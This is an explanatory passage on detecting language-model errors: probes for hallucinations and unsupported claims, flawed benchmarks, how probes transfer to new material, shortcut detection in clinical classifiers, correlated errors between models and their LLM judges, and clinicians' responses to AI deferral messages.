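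The table compares AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave its own words, so it is a form of plain confidence. For semantic entropy, the model answers the same question several times, and a program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The adapted probe also adds a small set of trained weights to the model, which can slightly change what the model writes.

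| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions came from collections that the researchers had not used for training. On long factual answers, when each signal wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine items, the adapted probe found 72% of the invented ones, while perplexity, a measure of the model's confidence, found 30%. However, the marks showing which items were invented contain errors. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the marking procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probes look for invented items, so they may miss a false statement that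 connects two real ones, such as a real drug and a disease it doesn't treat.

Obeso and colleagues then had the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The answers it still gave were more often right, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for a chatbot. The loss would matter less in a system that sent the doubtful answers to a person, provided there were enough people to read them.

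These probes look for false claims, whatever the source, while *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests probes that look for claims the supplied passages don't support. A separate model, the observer, reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, and a probe reads the observer's activations. The method can therefore check answers from a commercial model whose activations are secret. Trained on 15,090 annotated answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four observers. Asking the same observers whether an answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.73. The paper tested only one wording of this prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. Combining the probe with a program that marks unsupported spans raised the AUROC to 0.92.

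The probe was less useful where mistakes were rare. About 35% of all test answers contained something unsupported, compared with about 10% of the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers, the probe's F1 at its standard threshold was 0.40. A developer would need to set a new threshold for a more accurate model.

In at least one test, a model's activations predicted correctness no better than its confidence did. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered a multiple-choice question predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its calibrated confidence. Obeso and colleagues' results may differ partly because their probes read the activations for the answer itself.

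A probe may also mainly detect hard questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but was much worse at ranking several answers to the same question (0.65 and 0.64 for two models). A reviewer can still use such a probe to choose which questions to check, but not to pick the best of several answers.

Forecasts are a promising use of interpretability because no passage can show in advance whether they are right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than a forecasting model's stated ones. With better calibration, the share of forecasts that come true among those given a 70% probability should be closer to 70%.

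### Probes on unfamiliar material

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations comes from badly constructed tests. The paper compared 22 methods on six collections of answers. In four of these, the prompt contained both a right and a wrong answer, so a detector could succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of those four, a program that only compared the wording of the answers scored 0.98. The paper's own probe scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

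Two collections had no answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, the best probes averaged about 0.88 across twelve models, although comparing wording alone still scored 0.77 in the main test. On the other, RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to chance. (Their results table does list one method at 0.78, which conflicts with this.)

Rathmayr and colleagues also tested their probes on RAGTruth, and the probes scored 0.88 to 0.89. The amount of training data is the most likely reason for the difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers and held back a fifth for testing, so their probes learned from about 400. When Rathmayr and colleagues used 5,000 answers, their probes scored between 0.73 and 0.80. Testing on only 100 answers also gives a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, but that isn't enough to explain the whole gap. Nobody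 seems to have run the two methods under the same conditions.

Results on how well probes transfer to new material are just as divided:

- *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on each of four sets of questions and tested it on the others. Most of the AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector read both the question and the answer.
- In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they had learned from, but one scored about 0.28 on other kinds. Training on all the kinds together restored high scores.
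- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on positive statements got nearly everything backwards on statements containing "not" when they read a model's early layers. Probes that read the middle layers did well on both.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for medical questions coped with a change of register but failed when the questions came from a different set of exams.

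A signal that scores 0.28 is worse than a useless one, because it directs the reviewer away from the mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did better, but they scored only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries from another collection. A hospital that bought a probe trained elsewhere would therefore need to test it on its own notes. It could also keep checking random batches of unflagged predictions, like the 40 in the earlier example. Each batch should contain only one or two mistakes, so the hospital might need several batches to notice that the signal had stopped working.

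### Finding a shortcut in a whole model

Suppose a hospital's doctors use a special template for notes on suspected pneumonia, and a classifier learns to predict pneumonia from the template's heading. An engineer who sees the heading highlighted in one note may dismiss it. If the heading is the most strongly highlighted text in 80 of 100 pneumonia predictions, she has good reason to suspect a shortcut. She can test this by deleting the heading from the notes and counting how many predictions change.

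*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found something similar in real radiology notes, using a method that searches for concepts associated with a label. Notes labelled "no finding" often mentioned a "chest examination", and a classifier had learned the association. The classifier labelled a test sentence "no finding" even though it stated that the chest examination had found signs of disease. Adding the phrase to every note made the classifier miss about 2% more of the notes with findings, so its average effect was small. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes medical models that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality.

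Finding a shortcut helps a hospital decide whether to use the classifier, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient has pneumonia. To choose the 200 predictions to review, the hospital needs a score for each one, such as confidence, missing evidence or a probe's output. Word highlights can provide that score only with something like Ye and Durrett's second model, which learned from answers marked right or wrong which highlights go with mistakes. If the engineer knows that the classifier uses the heading as a shortcut, she could also send a doctor every prediction that changes when she removes it.

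However, she first has to suspect the heading. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and confirmed that they did by adding each mark to new images and counting how often the prediction changed. They also trained normal models that ignored the marks.

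The explanations highlighted a visible mark, such as the tag, when the researchers knew about it and explained predictions on images that contained it. The explanations were unreliable for the blur. On images without the marks, they did not clearly show that a model was defective. The methods that highlight parts of an image also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even for a normal model that ignored it.

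Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a defective model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who had heard about the shortcuts, the median was below 3 only for those who saw scores for named concepts, such as stripes.

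All these experiments used images, and shortcuts in text may be easier or harder to spot. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) searches the training data for attributes that make a label more or less likely, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. This method doesn't depend on someone noticing a pattern in the highlights.

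Highlights on medical notes have further problems. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) used LIME to highlight the words that influenced a model's predictions of whether patients with kidney stones would have a long hospital stay. The dataset contained 467 discharge summaries. In 20 test cases, deleting the one or two words that LIME ranked highest usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but the rest of the top ten had little effect. The words that LIME chose most often included "no", "and" and "Your".

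Like the deletions researchers use to measure faithfulness, LIME's random deletions can leave nonsense. Miok and colleagues made 500 broken versions of an invented note, and the model still predicted a long stay with more than 75% confidence for 17.2% of them. They warn that, because the deletions are random, LIME may highlight different words each time it runs on the same note. This is a reasonable concern, but they did not run LIME repeatedly to measure how much the highlights change.

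### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes. If an LLM judge makes mistakes independently of the model and wrongly approves 10% of bad answers, it will miss 10 of them. If the judge instead shares a false belief that caused 60 of the model's mistakes, it will miss at least those 60.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. The best available checker may therefore share more of a good model's mistakes than a weaker checker would. Using a different kind of model as the checker may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language models with specialised decision models as graders, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision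 model's confident errors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) suggests a way to find some errors without knowing the right answer. If a model asserts both a claim and its negation, one of them must be wrong. But a model that holds a false belief consistently will pass this test. A checker that compares an answer with a document is partly protected against this problem because it doesn't have to rely on its own beliefs, though it can still misread the document in the same way as the first model.

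### How people respond to flags

Estimates of the benefit of selective prediction often assume that when the system passes people a case, they work as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. An AI separately estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, it replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it deferred to them.

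The table gives the results for the predictions that the system would withhold.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from prompting unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the illness, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Compared with working without AI, missed treatments rose by about 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 among the others. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose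 which predictions to withhold, so a real signal, which can't use them, would do worse.

The experiment didn't test whether people become less careful with predictions that a system hasn't flagged. That seems likely, since one person Warren and colleagues interviewed saw no need to check high-confidence answers. Suppose a reader who skims all 1,000 predictions catches 40 of the 100 mistakes. Perplexity found 30% of invented items in long answers. If the reader checked only the predictions that such a weak signal flagged, they would catch at most 30 mistakes. If they instead checked only those flagged by a probe that found 72% of mistakes, they would do better than before as long as they caught more than 40 of the 72.
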